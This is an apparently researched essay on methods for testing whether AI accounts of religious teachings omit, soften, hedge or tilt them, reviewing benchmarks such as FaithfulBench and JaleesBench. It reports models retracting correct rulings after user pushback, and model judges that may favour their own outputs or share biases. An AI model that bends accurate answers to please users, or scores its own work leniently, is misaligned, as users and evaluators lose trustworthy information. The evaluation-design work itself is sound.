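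Members may also approve of a description because it flatters them, as Cantwell Smith warned. The tester can check for this by including an admiring description with a clear doctrinal error, such as saying that Latter-day Saints believe revelation ended with the Bible. If members accept it as often as they accept accurate descriptions, their approval reflects the tone and can't count as evidence of accuracy.

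## Teachings that are left out or made optional

Members of a religion can approve every sentence of a description that leaves out most of what their religion teaches them to do. Fact-checkers can miss this too, because they check the sentences they are given. To catch omissions, a tester has to decide what a good account should contain before reading any. The tester also has to compare how strongly the source and the account state each teaching, to catch any that have been softened.

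Researchers have done little to test whether AI accounts of religious teachings omit some teachings or present others as optional. The main studies of omission and softening look at AI advice, or count how often models mention religion.

### Listing the expected points in advance

The tester uses the reference to list the points an adequate answer must include. Two people should draw up lists separately and settle their differences before collecting any answers. Otherwise they will tend to notice gaps that confirm what they already suspected. Scorers then mark each point as present or missing, and coverage is the share of points present.

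The Catechism's paragraphs on divorce supply five points. Suppose a user asks what the Catholic Church teaches about divorce, and a model gives this invented answer:

> The Catholic Church regards marriage between baptised people as lifelong and discourages divorce. It accepts a civil divorce when that is the only way to protect legal rights or children, and it does not blame a spouse whose partner ended the marriage unjustly.

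| Expected point | In the account? | Strength in the Catechism | Strength in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consummated marriage between baptised people ends only with death | yes | settled | settled |
| Divorce is a grave offence | yes | forbidden | discouraged |
| A spouse who remarries is in a state of adultery | no | forbidden | none |
| A civil divorce is acceptable for certain purposes | yes | permitted | permitted |
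| An innocent spouse has broken no moral law | yes | settled | settled |

The account covers 80 percent of the points but omits the one that matters most to a divorced Catholic who is thinking of marrying again. It also softens one of the other two demanding points, while keeping both lenient points intact. Testers should therefore report coverage separately for demanding and lenient points.

The points also need to be concrete. One of Chao's scenarios is about whether Christians can treat the Father, Son and Spirit as three separate gods. The behaviours he fixed in advance include preserving "historic creedal Christian boundaries", and two scorers could easily disagree about whether an answer did that. They would disagree less about whether it stated that there is one God, that the three persons are distinct, and that each is fully God.

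A model that writes 50 words will leave out more than one that writes 500, so the tester should ask every model for the same length and keep the list of teachings to check short enough to fit. A follow-up question, such as "Does the Church teach anything else about this?", helps explain the gaps. If the missing point appears in the second answer, the model had the information and left it out by default.

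### Comparing must, should and may

The last two columns of the table compare strength. For duties, the simplest scale has three steps: must, should and may. The Polish bishops' 2019 decree on marriage preparation uses all three, at least as paraphrased in *Proclaiming the truth about marriage in the AI era* (Bierzyński, 2026). Engaged couples must complete a course, they should go to confession before the wedding, and the Church may require any existing psychiatric records. An account softens the first rule by one step if it only "encourages" couples to take the course, and hardens the second if it makes confession compulsory.

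Testers should count softened and hardened points separately, because the two would cancel out in an average. They should also use the tradition's own grades where it has them. Muslim jurists sort acts into obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked and forbidden, and an English "should" could mean either of the first two. Doctrines need a different scale, perhaps settled, widely held and disputed.

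Attributing a teaching to a religion does not soften it. "Catholics believe that the Eucharist is the Body of Christ" reports the doctrine fully, while "some Catholics believe" would soften it. The Catholic Faith Index can still penalise the first wording as neutral.

Disagreeing with a teaching is also different from softening it. Bierzyński told 15 chatbots to rate 20 statements from the Polish decree "as an intelligent being with your own beliefs", using numbers only. On a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), the average rating was 2.17, and the chatbots disagreed in two-thirds of their ratings. He concludes that chatbots conform poorly to Catholic teaching, but a model that rejects a rule may still describe it accurately. The same statements could be used to test for softening if the prompt asked what the decree requires.

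A tester who reused these statements would first have to check that each is as strict as the actual teaching. In one statement, a Catholic marrying a non-Catholic "must guarantee" the Catholic upbringing of all their children. Canon law asks the Catholic for a sincere promise to do everything in their power to bring this about. If the stricter wording were the reference, a model that described the promise correctly would seem to understate the requirement.

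Chao's benchmark gives a rough idea of how often models soften central doctrines. His judges tagged 54 of the 2,198 answers that models gave without special instructions (2.5 percent) as treating a primary doctrine as optional. Only about a fifth of his scenarios concern primary doctrine, so if all the tags fell on those, the rate there would be roughly 12 percent. Instructing models to reason carefully and stay within the evidence reduced the count to 38.

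The true figures may be higher. In a smaller set of answers, reviewers role-played by GPT-5.4 found 98 cases of this fault that the judges had missed. Role-play is weak evidence, but Chao's explanation is plausible: a model judge may reward an evasive answer that sounds balanced. Scorers are less likely to make this mistake if they have to write down the exact words that express a duty in the source and in the account before comparing them.

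### When a Catholic teaching becomes a generally Christian one

An account can also omit a teaching by describing it so broadly that nothing distinctive remains. In *Equivocation and Erosion*, a University of Notre Dame case study of Catholicism, Lad, Karr and four colleagues argue that models trained on vast amounts of text tend to equivocate or blend different perspectives. They grant that this can make information widely accessible, but say it can also dilute the tenets that set Catholicism apart. Kadous and colleagues summarise the finding as models flattening distinct theological claims into generalised perspectives.

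The sentence "Christ is present to believers in Communion" is true of Catholic teaching, but also of Lutheran and much Reformed teaching. It leaves out the Catholic teaching that the bread and wine change. A tester can catch this kind of omission by asking whether members of a neighbouring church could accept every sentence as a description of their own beliefs. If they could, the account has left out whatever distinguishes the two churches.

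Researchers can divide the list of expected points in the same way, into those that a neighbouring church shares and those it rejects. If models blend traditions, their answers should cover a smaller share of the second group. If the answers cover an equally small share of both groups, they are probably just too short.

A case study of one tradition cannot show whether AI accounts leave out more of Catholicism's teachings than of other traditions'. They may well leave out less, because there is so much Catholic text to learn from. A smaller church whose teachings mostly overlap with those of a larger one seems more likely to lose its distinctive teachings. Blending the teachings of different churches is less of a fault when the user asks what Christians in general believe, although a good answer would still mention that churches differ.

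### Advice before and after the user names a faith

The largest study of softening is FaithfulBench, whose Protestant section appeared earlier. Its method comes from *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026), a test of the counsel that AI systems give to Sunni Muslims. Kadous and Olsen based that test on *Riyad al-Salihin*, a thirteenth-century collection of Qur'anic verses and hadith with 372 chapters on virtues and vices. They grouped chapters that would measure the same thing and wrote one scenario for each usable group, 140 in all. In each scenario, a user describes a personal dilemma, asks for help, and pushes back once against the answer.

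FaithfulBench extended this to 555 scenarios across seven religions and a secular control based on Western philosophy. Kadous and colleagues tested five models under three conditions: no information about the user, one line identifying the user as a practising member of the tradition, or a page-long guide to good counsel in that tradition. With six kinds of pushback, this produced 49,950 conversations, which two model judges scored from −1 to +1.

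The gap between the best- and worst-served traditions was 0.55 when the models had no information about the user. It fell to 0.31 with the one-line description and 0.23 with the guide. Kadous and colleagues conclude that the models can mostly serve these users but fail to detect when they should.

Two features of the design weaken that conclusion. The judges also received the guide, so giving it to a model revealed much of what they would look for. The one-line description is therefore better evidence than the guide that the models already had the relevant knowledge. Scores near the top of a scale also have less room to differ, so the gap would shrink even if every tradition's score moved the same fraction of the way to the top.

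The published averages suggest that this happened. Catholicism and Sunni Islam, which most often require a definite ruling, together averaged −0.03 without any information and +0.71 with the guide. Buddhism, Taoism and the secular control averaged +0.45 without any information and +0.85 with the guide. The shortfall from a perfect +1 fell by a little over 70 percent in both groups, from 1.03 to 0.29 in the first and from 0.55 to 0.15 in the second. With the guide, the shortfall was still nearly twice as large for Catholicism and Sunni Islam as for the other group.

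These scores also reflect the models' answers after the user pushed back. Naming the faith roughly doubled the share of correct first answers, but the models then partly retracted about one in six of those answers. In one of the six kinds of pushback, the user asks the model to skip the religion and just be practical. Models that had only the one-line description often kept their practical advice and dropped the religious requirement. Models with the guide were more likely to keep both.

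### A Friday prayer that becomes a preference

In one scenario, a model stated a ruling correctly and then softened it. A new employee has a weekly client meeting at the same time as Jumu'ah, the Friday congregational prayer. He plans to skip the mosque and pray alone at work, and wants help arranging it. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, correctly explained that Jumu'ah is a distinct obligation that Muslims perform as a congregation. It then told him, "Only you can decide if deferring Jumu'ah for this season is acceptable", and called staying for the meeting a "strategic choice". One judge scored the answer −1 and the other −0.5.

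A scorer who checked each sentence separately would find the duty stated in full in one sentence and made optional in another. The fairest rule is to score the weakest version of the duty that the account gives, unless the source allows the exception. For instance, Sunni jurists excuse a man who is ill, so an account that left him to judge whether he is too ill to attend would not be softening the duty.

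In this example, Inkling evidently recognised both the ruling and the user's religion but still softened the ruling, which fits badly with the view that models' main failure is not recognising whom they are serving. The model received no information about the user in this condition, but his question made his religion obvious. Kadous and Olsen count 42 of their 140 scenarios as depending on a specifically Islamic ritual or ruling, and they point out that a model can miss the user's religion only in the other 98.

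The marking guides can omit teachings too. In another scenario from JaleesBench, a user wants to reconcile two estranged brothers by falsely telling each that the other has said kind things about him. Ansari, the Islamic assistant, called the plan permissible and praiseworthy and wrote the messages. Kadous and Olsen report that Ansari got the lowest possible score under every kind of pushback, for misapplying a real dispensation that allows well-meant untruths between people who have quarrelled. But *Riyad al-Salihin* has a chapter on permitted lies, which includes a hadith that someone who makes peace by passing on good words is not a liar. Many jurists have applied that hadith to cases much like this one. The chapter would belong on any list of points expected in an account of Islamic teaching on lying.

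### Eight therapeutic assumptions

Kadous and colleagues looked for a pattern in the failures. They read a sample of low-scoring answers to users who had not named a faith, and identified eight assumptions that they trace to secular counselling psychology:

1. A person's own choice is the highest good.
2. An adviser should explore and offer options instead of giving directions.
3. Strain in a relationship calls for boundaries, and distance is a legitimate remedy.
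4. Feelings are evidence about a situation, and guilt is a symptom to relieve.
5. The aim is to feel and function better, rather than to repent or be transformed.
6. No way of life ranks above another.
7. People can renegotiate vows and duties that no longer serve them.
8. Telling people that they are wrong may harm them.

The fourth example is from a conversation with a user who had betrayed a friend and wanted to feel forgiven without confessing. Claude Sonnet 5 at first declined to help with that. When the user insisted, it replied that moving on without a confession could be "just landing the plane" for someone who had already faced what they did. In the marking guide, which is based on Eastern Christian sources, the guilt is a reason to go and make peace with the friend.

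Kadous and colleagues describe the list as their own qualitative reading, not "a blind double-coded taxonomy", in which two people would label the answers independently without knowing the scores. They read only failures, so the same assumptions might be just as common in answers that scored well. They also grant that these assumptions are defensible in secular counselling, and often best practice there.

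Several of the assumptions are about the purpose of advice and would have little effect on an account of what a religion teaches, but the second and sixth could affect its wording. A model that avoids giving directions might write that Muslims "are encouraged to" attend Friday prayer, or that many Catholics "choose to" confess before receiving Communion. Testers could check this by collecting accounts of duties that the reference treats as binding and counting how many use a verb of choice or encouragement.

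### Counting mentions of religion

Wingate and colleagues tested for a more basic omission, in which an answer doesn't mention religion at all. Most of their questions came from a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. From about 1.2 million candidates, a language model picked some 4,500 whose answers would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. Another model and then the researchers cut these to 205, and members of the consortium and their partners added 138. Each of 1,125 Americans rated ten of the 343 questions on how much they would expect religion in the answer.

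The final benchmark has 150 questions. On average, the 27 models mentioned religion in about 8 percent of their answers. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reported that Americans expected religion in 45 to 59 percent of answers, depending on the topic, while models mentioned it in 5 to 16 percent. On grief, the figures were 59 and 16 percent.

Those percentages exaggerate the gap because the researchers kept the questions on which people and models differed most. Each question had only about 33 ratings, which gives a margin of error of 17 points, so some questions were kept because, by chance, their raters were people who expected religion to be mentioned. If half of all people expected it on each of the 343 questions, and models rarely mentioned it on any of them, the 150 questions with the highest ratings would still average about 58 percent.

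The researchers could remove the chance effect by using half of the ratings to choose the questions and the other half to measure the gap. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because people's ratings were higher than the models' in every category of the full pool. But Wingate and colleagues caution that the two scales are not strictly comparable, because one measures expectations and the other measures behaviour.

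The survey's wording adds to the uncertainty because it asked about "ethical, moral or religious questions" that might come up between "two ordinary people", so it did not measure what people expect from a chatbot. The typical rating was 3 out of 5, which meant "maybe". Across all 343 questions, people's expectations and the models' behaviour were only weakly correlated (0.257).

The selection may also explain a contradiction in the paper. According to its abstract, models mention religion more readily for abstract questions about death, meaning and truth than for practical ones such as grief. But in the results for the 150 questions, grief is among the topics where models mentioned religion most, and ethics and the meaning of life are among those where they mentioned it least. If models brought up religion when users asked about death or truth, many of those questions would have shown little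 mismatch and so would not have been selected.

Even the simple rule of crediting any mention of religion is hard to apply consistently. In one of the paper's examples, a user who made many mistakes in the past year asks what to do, and GPT-5.4 suggests talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". Wingate and colleagues present this as an answer with no religious content, although their rule credits mentions of a religious leader.

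### Whether a secular question needs a religious answer

The opposing view is that a secular answer to a secular question is appropriate. The clearest case is another of the paper's examples, "How old is the universe?" GPT-5.4 answered that it is about 13.8 billion years old and described the evidence. Wingate and colleagues count the lack of creation narratives as an omission. Many religious people would be puzzled to get a creation narrative in reply, and a user who wants to know what Genesis or the Qur'an teaches about origins can ask.

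Another difficulty is deciding which religion to mention. Catholics were the largest religious group in the survey, at 21.9 percent, followed by people who were "nothing in particular", at 18.3 percent. A model that recommended confession to everyone who regretted a mistake would mostly be addressing people who belong to another tradition or to none. Wingate and colleagues accept that companies may reasonably worry about seeming to proselytise.

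Some critics are suspicious of the researchers. Goodwins (2026) notes in *LLMs are closer to religion than they appear*, an opinion column in The Register, that religiously affiliated universities led the study. The universities' interest in the subject is a good reason to examine how they chose the questions, but it isn't evidence that models mention religion often.

Wingate and colleagues reply that a secular answer isn't necessarily a neutral one. This argument is strongest when a model lists people to talk to. Wingate told Axios that models suggest parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not a pastor, a rabbi or an imam. Adding clergy to such a list takes a few words and assumes nothing about the user. Religious content in an answer about cosmology is much harder to justify.

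The dispute is sharper when the user names a faith and then asks the model to ignore it. In one FaithfulBench scenario, a Catholic has to make medical decisions for a dying father in a place where assisted dying is legal, and the siblings favour it. GPT-5.6 Terra first explained that the Church cannot approve it and recommended palliative care and a priest, which the judge scored +1. The user then asked the model to "set the faith aside for a second" and say what was sensible. The model replied that in secular ethics the father's free choice would carry very great weight, and its score fell to −1.

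Kadous and colleagues count this as a failure because people often argue against advice they don't want to hear. But the user had explicitly asked for a secular view, and refusing would have withheld information. The model could have given the secular view and added that the Church's teaching was unchanged.

None of this is a problem for accounts of teaching. A user who asks what Catholicism teaches is already asking for religious content, and the correct answer doesn't depend on whether they have set their faith aside. So a model could score zero on Wingate's benchmark and still describe every religion accurately when asked.

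### Asking for the ruling and the advice separately

FaithfulBench provides indirect evidence about how models describe religious teachings. The one-line description names the user's religion but gives no information about it, so any improvement it produces must come from knowledge the model already had. This suggests that many failures with users whose religion is not stated come from how models advise people rather than from ignorance of the teaching. It does not show how the models would describe that teaching if asked.

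Testers could easily find out, because each FaithfulBench scenario comes with a marking guide that cites the relevant religious texts. They could ask a model what Sunni Islam teaches about missing Friday prayer for a routine meeting, then give it the new employee's request in a separate conversation. They would score the first answer on whether it includes the relevant teachings and how strongly it states them, and the second as advice.

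If the model presents the ruling as binding in the first answer but optional in the second, its account of the teaching is accurate and the softening comes from how it gives advice. If it softens the ruling in both answers, its account is also inaccurate. Inkling's reply looks like the first case because it explained the obligation correctly before treating it as a choice, but that is one answer from one model.

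## How to tell one-sided selection from ordinary error

A model that gets 30 out of 40 accounts wrong may know little about the religion, or it may keep presenting the same side of it. The number of errors is the same either way, so a tester has to check whether the errors favor one side. Few of the published tests recorded this.

### What each test could detect

| Test | Reference | Question type | Scorer | Tilt it could detect |
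|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham's 2025 benchmark | Guides by seven evangelical scholars | Doctrine, and whether it is true | The same scholars | Any departure from evangelical teaching, without its cause |
| Catholic Faith Index | Catholic doctrine | Doctrine and morals | One model judge | None reliably, since it penalises neutral reporting |
| SimBench | Surveys | Predicted answers of groups | Distance formula | Western, if it covered more believers in Asia |
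| FiqhQA | Encyclopedia of four Sunni schools | Rulings, school named | GPT-4o | Weak knowledge of one school, but no default |
| IslamicMMLU | Encyclopedia of four Sunni schools | Rulings, some with no school named | Answer key | Majority, among Sunni schools only |
| FMG-Bench | Doctrines ranked by importance | Christian belief and pastoral care | Three model judges | Softening of central doctrines |
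| Latter-day Saint exam | Unpublished answers | History and doctrine | Answer key | Majority, if wrong answers echo other churches |
| *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* | The same conversion in reverse | Advice on converting | GPT 5.4 | Preference for one religion over another |
| Wingate and colleagues | Survey of US adults | Everyday advice | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Silence about religion |
| FaithfulBench, by Kadous and colleagues | Each tradition's texts | Advice | Two model judges | Softening, in advice only |

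None of these tests asked the same questions about a strict and a liberal branch of one religion, so they can't distinguish a liberal tilt from a habit of avoiding firm statements. FaithfulBench scores are positive or negative depending on whether the advice supports the user's tradition, so advice that is far too harsh and advice that is far too lax could both score −1.

A better test can borrow from several existing ones. It would take its reference from a text the tradition accepts, as FiqhQA does, and include questions with and without a branch named. Like the conversion study, it would cover both directions. It would use judges from more than one company, as FaithfulBench does, but the questions would ask for accounts of religious teachings instead of advice.

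### Recording the direction of each miss

The tester places the reference and the account on the same scale and subtracts:

signed error = position of the account − position of the reference

For rules about conduct, the scale could run from forbidden (−2) through discouraged (−1), left to the individual (0) and accepted (+1) to encouraged (+2). The Catechism forbids contraception, so an account that says the Church discourages it has an error of +1, towards the liberal side. The Catechism accepts civil divorce when it is the only way to protect children, so an account that says the Church forbids every divorce has an error of −3, towards the strict side.

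The average of the signed errors measures tilt, and the average of their absolute values measures inaccuracy. A model with errors of +2 and −2 has an average inaccuracy of 2 but no tilt. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* makes a similar distinction. For each religion, it subtracts the average rating for leaving from the average rating for joining. It calls the signed difference "directional preference" and the absolute difference "asymmetry".

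Another of the study's measures, "signed distance from neutral", is less useful. It adds up how far the two ratings lie from the neutral score of 4, then makes the total positive if joining has the higher rating and negative if leaving does. A model that rates joining atheism at 5.6 and leaving it at 5.5 scores +3.1, but if the two ratings swapped places, it would score −3.1. Subtracting the leaving rating from the joining rating avoids this problem, since the results would be +0.1 and −0.1. Models tended to support both joining and leaving atheism, so some of their apparently large disagreements about it may come from tiny differences in ratings.

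Signed error can mislead when the correct answer is at one end of the scale. An account of a strict prohibition can err only by being too lenient, because nothing is stricter than "forbidden". If a tester asked only about prohibitions, every error would be on the lenient side, whatever the model. The questions need to leave room for errors in both directions, or include as many rules from one end of the scale as from the other.

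### An example with 40 questions

Suppose a tester asks a model 40 questions about what Orthodox Judaism teaches, chosen so that a wrong answer could as easily be too liberal as too strict. The model matches the reference answer on 10 of them. Of its 30 wrong answers, 21 are too liberal and 9 are too strict.

The 10 matches have no direction, so the tester sets them aside. If the model had no tilt, each miss would be like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of at least 21 heads in 30 tosses is:

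[C(30,21) + C(30,22) + … + C(30,30)] ÷ 2³⁰ = 22,964,087 ÷ 1,073,741,824 = 0.021

Here C(30,21) is the number of ways to choose 21 items from 30. A split of 21 to 9 the other way would have been just as surprising, so the tester doubles the result to 0.043. A model with no tilt would produce a split at least this uneven in about one test in 23. The usual limit is 0.05, so 0.043 falls just below it, while a split of 20 to 10 would give 0.099, which is above it.

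The limit has to be lower when the tester looks for several tilts. With separate tests for liberal, Western and majority tilt, a common rule is to divide 0.05 by three, which gives 0.017. The split would have to be at least 22 to 8, which has a probability of 0.016. When testing 20 models for one kind of tilt, the limit is 0.0025 and the split would have to be at least 24 to 6.

Failing to find a tilt is weak evidence that there is none. If 70 percent of a model's misses were liberal in the long run, a sample of 30 misses would include at least 21 liberal ones only about 59 percent of the time. To detect a tilt of that size four times out of five, the tester needs about 50 misses, which requires more than 50 questions.

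The calculation also assumes the misses are independent. If 12 of the 40 questions concern sexual ethics, a single habit could produce 12 liberal misses. The tester should spread the questions over many subjects and count closely related ones as a single question.

### When hedging looks like liberal tilt

Hedging is the error most likely to be mistaken for one-sided selection. A model that hedges moves every account towards the middle, perhaps by adding that views differ or that the matter is personal. Its errors therefore all make a strict tradition sound more liberal, or a liberal one more conservative, because firm acceptance becomes hesitant acceptance.

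There is some evidence of this habit. In *Artificial Intelligence’s Understanding of Religion* (2024), Ruth and Yossi Tsuria talked with several AI tools about Judaism, Islam and Christianity and concluded that the tools emphasised diversity of opinion and struggled to represent complex religious issues.

The Gospel Coalition's second benchmark, which its French-language branch, Évangile21, published in October 2026, illustrates the difficulty. Graham and Noble (2026) tested 46 models in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*. They call pluralism an unhelpful default answer to basic questions of theology and ethics, such as whether adultery is wrong if the other spouse fully consents. The models' average ethics score was 2.3 out of 5, but it rose to 3.9 when the questions asked about right and wrong "in Christianity".

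The lower score isn't evidence of a tilt in accounts of Christian teaching, because the questions behind it didn't ask for such accounts. Graham and Noble don't expect Christian ethics from a secular company's model unless the user requests it. The remaining shortfall of 1.1 points is more relevant. They also found that scores varied enormously from one of the Ten Commandments to another, and that American models departed sharply from Christian sexual ethics. Equal hedging on every subject would not produce this pattern, but heavier hedging on controversial subjects, including sex, might. A benchmark that takes all its answers from conservative Christians can't show whether the cause is one-sided selection or uneven hedging.

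The remedy is to add a liberal body. Reform Judaism is a good choice because it shares texts and festivals with Orthodox Judaism and differs from it on many of the same questions. The tester asks the 40 questions again, this time about Reform teaching, and calculates the average signed error for each body. If the Orthodox answers average −1 on the scale and the Reform answers average +1, then:

tilt = (Orthodox error + Reform error) ÷ 2

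hedging = (Orthodox error − Reform error) ÷ 2

| Invented model | Error on Orthodox teaching | Error on Reform teaching | Tilt | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| C | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.4 | 0.3 |

Models A and B look the same on Orthodox teaching, but their errors on Reform teaching show that A hedges and B tilts. Model C does both. A hedging figure of 0.5 means that hedging moves the model's answer halfway from the true position to the middle of the scale.

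The tester partly chooses where the middle of the scale is. If a model drifts towards the centre of American opinion, and that centre is on the liberal side of the scale, the calculation will count some of the drift as tilt. That would be fair, since the model would be shifting its accounts of both branches towards a liberal position.

The liberal body must also take a definite position on the question being tested. Reform Judaism leaves many observances to individual conscience, so "it is up to the individual" is often the correct account, and hedging would be hard to distinguish from it. Reform's position on descent is a better test. American Reform rabbis resolved in 1983 that a child with one Jewish parent, mother or father, is presumed Jewish if public acts of Jewish identification follow. Orthodox rabbis require a Jewish mother or a conversion. A hedging account might say that some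 Reform rabbis are open to counting the father's side, which makes a settled policy sound tentative.

Quakers are useful for the same reason, if the tester names the right group. Quakers in Britain decided in 2009 to treat same-sex marriages the same as opposite-sex ones. But Kenya has more Quakers than any other country, and most of them belong to conservative evangelical bodies. If a model describes the British position when asked about "Quakers", its liberal answer may reflect a Western tilt.

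### Controls for Western and majority tilt

To test for Western tilt, the tester chooses questions that adherents in the West and elsewhere answer differently in surveys. The model answers each question in English, first with no country named and then with a country named. It then answers both versions in that country's main language.

Suppose the reference is a survey of Thai Buddhists. If the model's answer to an English question that names no country matches American Buddhists, but its answer about Thailand is correct, the model can give the Thai position but defaults to the American one. If the answer about Thailand also leans towards American views, naming the country hasn't removed the bias. If the answer with no country named is accurate in Thai but not in English, the model is using the user's language as a clue to the country, which would mislead a Thai person who writes in English.

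The tester can count how many misses fall on the Western side of the local figure and how many on the other, then apply the same coin-toss calculation. To separate Western tilt from secular tilt, the test needs some questions on which the Western figure is more religious than the local one and some on which it is less religious. The surveys of Buddhists include both kinds of question. American Buddhists, for instance, are more likely than Thai Buddhists to affirm something spiritual beyond nature.

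Lower accuracy outside English does not by itself show one-sided selection. All six models in FiqhQA did worse in Arabic, but errors caused by poor command of a language should fall on both sides of the reference. Translation can also make errors look one-sided if the translated word for a duty is weaker than the original, so native speakers who know the religion should check the strength of such words.

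Few studies have used these controls. FaithfulBench is only in English, and the conversion study leaves other languages and locations to future work. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates AI essays on Islamic topics, recommends tests written first in Arabic, with scholars who are native speakers.

To test for majority tilt, the tester compares the answers an AI gives by default with those it gives when the question names a branch, as in the tests of Islamic law. The tester also records whether each error in an account of a small branch moves towards the largest branch's position. An account of Latter-day Saint belief that described God as a Trinity would be an error of this kind.

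Testers should also measure coverage in default answers by listing the minority positions an answer is expected to mention and checking which ones appear. The list should include groups on both sides of the majority. For example, Mennonites are stricter than most churches on whether Christians may fight in wars, and Quakers in Britain are more liberal than most on same-sex marriage. A model that leaves out both groups favours the majority, while one that reliably mentions the liberal minorities and omits the strict ones has a liberal tilt.

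### How far to trust a model judge

People can't read tens of thousands of answers, so most of these studies use a model judge. The tester gives the judge a rubric, the reference and one answer, and asks for a score and usually a reason. FaithfulBench did not show its judges whether the model under test had been told the user's religion.

A judge can share the bias of the model it scores. If tuning has pushed both toward gentle wording, the judge may accept "Catholics are encouraged to attend Sunday Mass" as a fair summary, though attendance is an obligation. Using a judge from another company only partly guards against this, because companies train on overlapping text and reward similar styles. In several studies, the judge scored its own answers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did for Wingate and colleagues and GPT 5.4 did in the conversion study.

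The way testers pick a judge can preserve a bias that all the candidates share. The conversion study compared six candidates and chose GPT 5.4 because its ratings agreed best with those of the other five. This procedure finds the most typical judge, so it would not reveal a bias common to all six.

Different scoring methods can also rank the same texts differently. Mushtaq and colleagues collected 150 essays from three systems. OpenAI's o3, which could look up Qur'anic verses and search the web, gave GPT-4o an average of 3.93 out of 5 for Islamic accuracy and Ansari 3.68. But when a second agent with the same tools compared the essays side by side, it ranked Ansari's most accurate on 42 of the 50 topics. One person reviewed the results and changed nothing, but that review doesn't explain why the two methods favored different systems. The researchers recommend using judges from several companies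 and panels of three to five scholars from different schools and regions.

#### What a correlation of 0.831 means

FaithfulBench has the largest check on model judges. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same 99,898 items, and their scores correlated at 0.831, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Their scores were identical for 75.4 percent of items and within half a point of each other for 93.9 percent. The correlation fell to 0.684 when the models under test had the full guide, mainly because most scores were then close to the maximum.

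The results don't depend much on which of the two judges did the scoring. Without the guide, both judges ranked the five models in the same order. In an earlier pilot the correlation was only 0.75, so the team had the second judge score everything.

The correlation between the two judges' scores doesn't establish that the scores are correct. It would be the same if both judges were too lenient by 0.3 points on every answer. Part of their agreement also comes from following the same marking guidance.

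The correlation of 0.831 between the two judges doesn't establish how closely either one tracks the answers' actual quality, because errors they share also raise it. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of the answer's actual quality, an error both judges share and an error of its own, and that these vary independently. With no shared error, each judge's scores would correlate with actual quality at √0.831, or 0.91. If shared error made up half of the variance the judges' scores share, that correlation would be √0.4155, or 0.64.

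Kadous and colleagues looked for self-favouritism. When no information about the user was given, Opus scored Gemini's answers 0.03 points lower than Gemini did, which they call a small but real bias. Their own figures make this doubtful, because Opus also scored Inkling's answers 0.04 points lower than Gemini did, and self-favouritism would not explain that gap. Opus comes from the same company as Claude Sonnet 5, the only one of the five tested models that it scored higher than Gemini did. The difference was 0.002 points, so any favouritism was tiny.

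No human raters scored the full set. Specialists in Sunni Islam, Judaism and Catholicism, who all co-wrote the paper, each audited their own tradition using a sample of ten scenarios. The Judaism audit led to corrections in the marking guidance for four scenarios. Both judges had been following the uncorrected guidance, so agreement between them could not have exposed the problem. Rescoring the answers with the corrected guidance barely changed the averages.

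#### How experts should check the judge

The conversion study's six human raters, all from the research group, had an agreement of 0.90 with GPT 5.4, where 1 is perfect. But the 28 answers included four at each of the seven rating levels, and agreement looks better on a sample with so many extreme cases. The paper also contradicts itself by attributing GPT 5.4's higher ratings for Gemini's answers to GPT 5.4 reading such answers as discouraging.

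A good check would therefore report the direction of each disagreement between judge and experts. Experts from both strict and liberal branches should score the answers without seeing the judge's score or the model's name. They should score some answers on which the model judges agreed, because judges can agree by making the same error. If 30 disagreements split 22 to 8, the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction by chance is the same 0.016 as before, and the judge itself is probably biased in one direction.

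The tester can also plant errors to check the judge. An expert makes two altered copies of each accurate account, one a step too lenient and one a step too strict, then counts how many of each kind the judge catches. Suppose it catches 60 percent of the lenient errors and 90 percent of the strict ones. A model that made 27 lenient errors and 18 strict ones would then appear to have made about 16 of each, which would hide its tilt toward leniency.

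### Repeats, rewording, updates and leaks

Models usually give somewhat different answers each time, so one answer per question can mislead. Wingate and colleagues asked each question once because mentions of religion hadn't seemed to vary between runs in informal trials. The FaithfulBench team also collected each conversation only once and didn't measure how much the answers would vary. When they reran one judge, about 3 percent of its scores switched between positive and negative.

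The *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive* (2026), from the media research centre ZeMKI at the University of Bremen, takes repetition further. It contains 960 answers to a religious question, given by four models in the roles of six Christian and six Muslim theological characters. Each combination of model and character has ten answers from the web interface and ten from the developer interface (API). Role-play is closer to imitation than to a descriptive account, but the same design would work for named answers.

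If a tester collects ten answers to each of 40 questions, the sample size is still 40. Treating the 400 answers as independent would make a slight lean look overwhelming. The right procedure is to average the ten signed errors for each question and record one direction per question.

Wording can also affect the result. In the conversion study, replacing "feeling drawn" with "I've decided" did not change the overall pattern. To test AI accounts of a religion's teachings, several people from inside and outside the religion should each write their own version of every question. A tilt that appears in only one version is probably caused by its wording.

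Findings can go out of date quickly. In the 2025 Gospel Coalition test, the Chinese model DeepSeek gave the most orthodox answers, but a year later Graham and Noble found that Chinese models no longer outperformed American ones in theological reliability. Testers should record the exact version and date of every model, including the judge. They should also rescore the same set of old answers in each round, because a change in those scores means the judge has changed. This check would have helped Gloo, whose score for one model fell by five points although the model's weights were fixed.

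Public questions can end up in training data. FaithfulBench's scenarios and marking guidance are on the web, so a future model could learn the expected answers without getting better at other questions. Testers can keep half the questions private and compare the scores on the two halves. They can also write new questions after a model is released.

A companion experiment to FaithfulBench shows why the private half matters. Its developers trained a version of Google's Gemma 4 on answers that judges had approved. The model's scores rose by 0.90 points on scenarios left out of the training, so it had learned more than a list of answers. But those scenarios came from the same collection and had the same kind of marking guidance, so the model may partly have learned what these judges reward. Only human scorers or a differently designed test could reveal whether it did.

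### The interfaith benchmark announced in July 2026

The Institute for Islamic, Christian, and Jewish Studies (ICJS) announced its Interfaith Benchmark 1.0 on July 28, 2026. The benchmark is meant to measure disparities in how models treat the three religions and to find the questions most prone to religious bias. No results had appeared by early December. The ICJS project page, *AI Through an Interfaith Lens*, listed the announcement and an August interview, but no scores.

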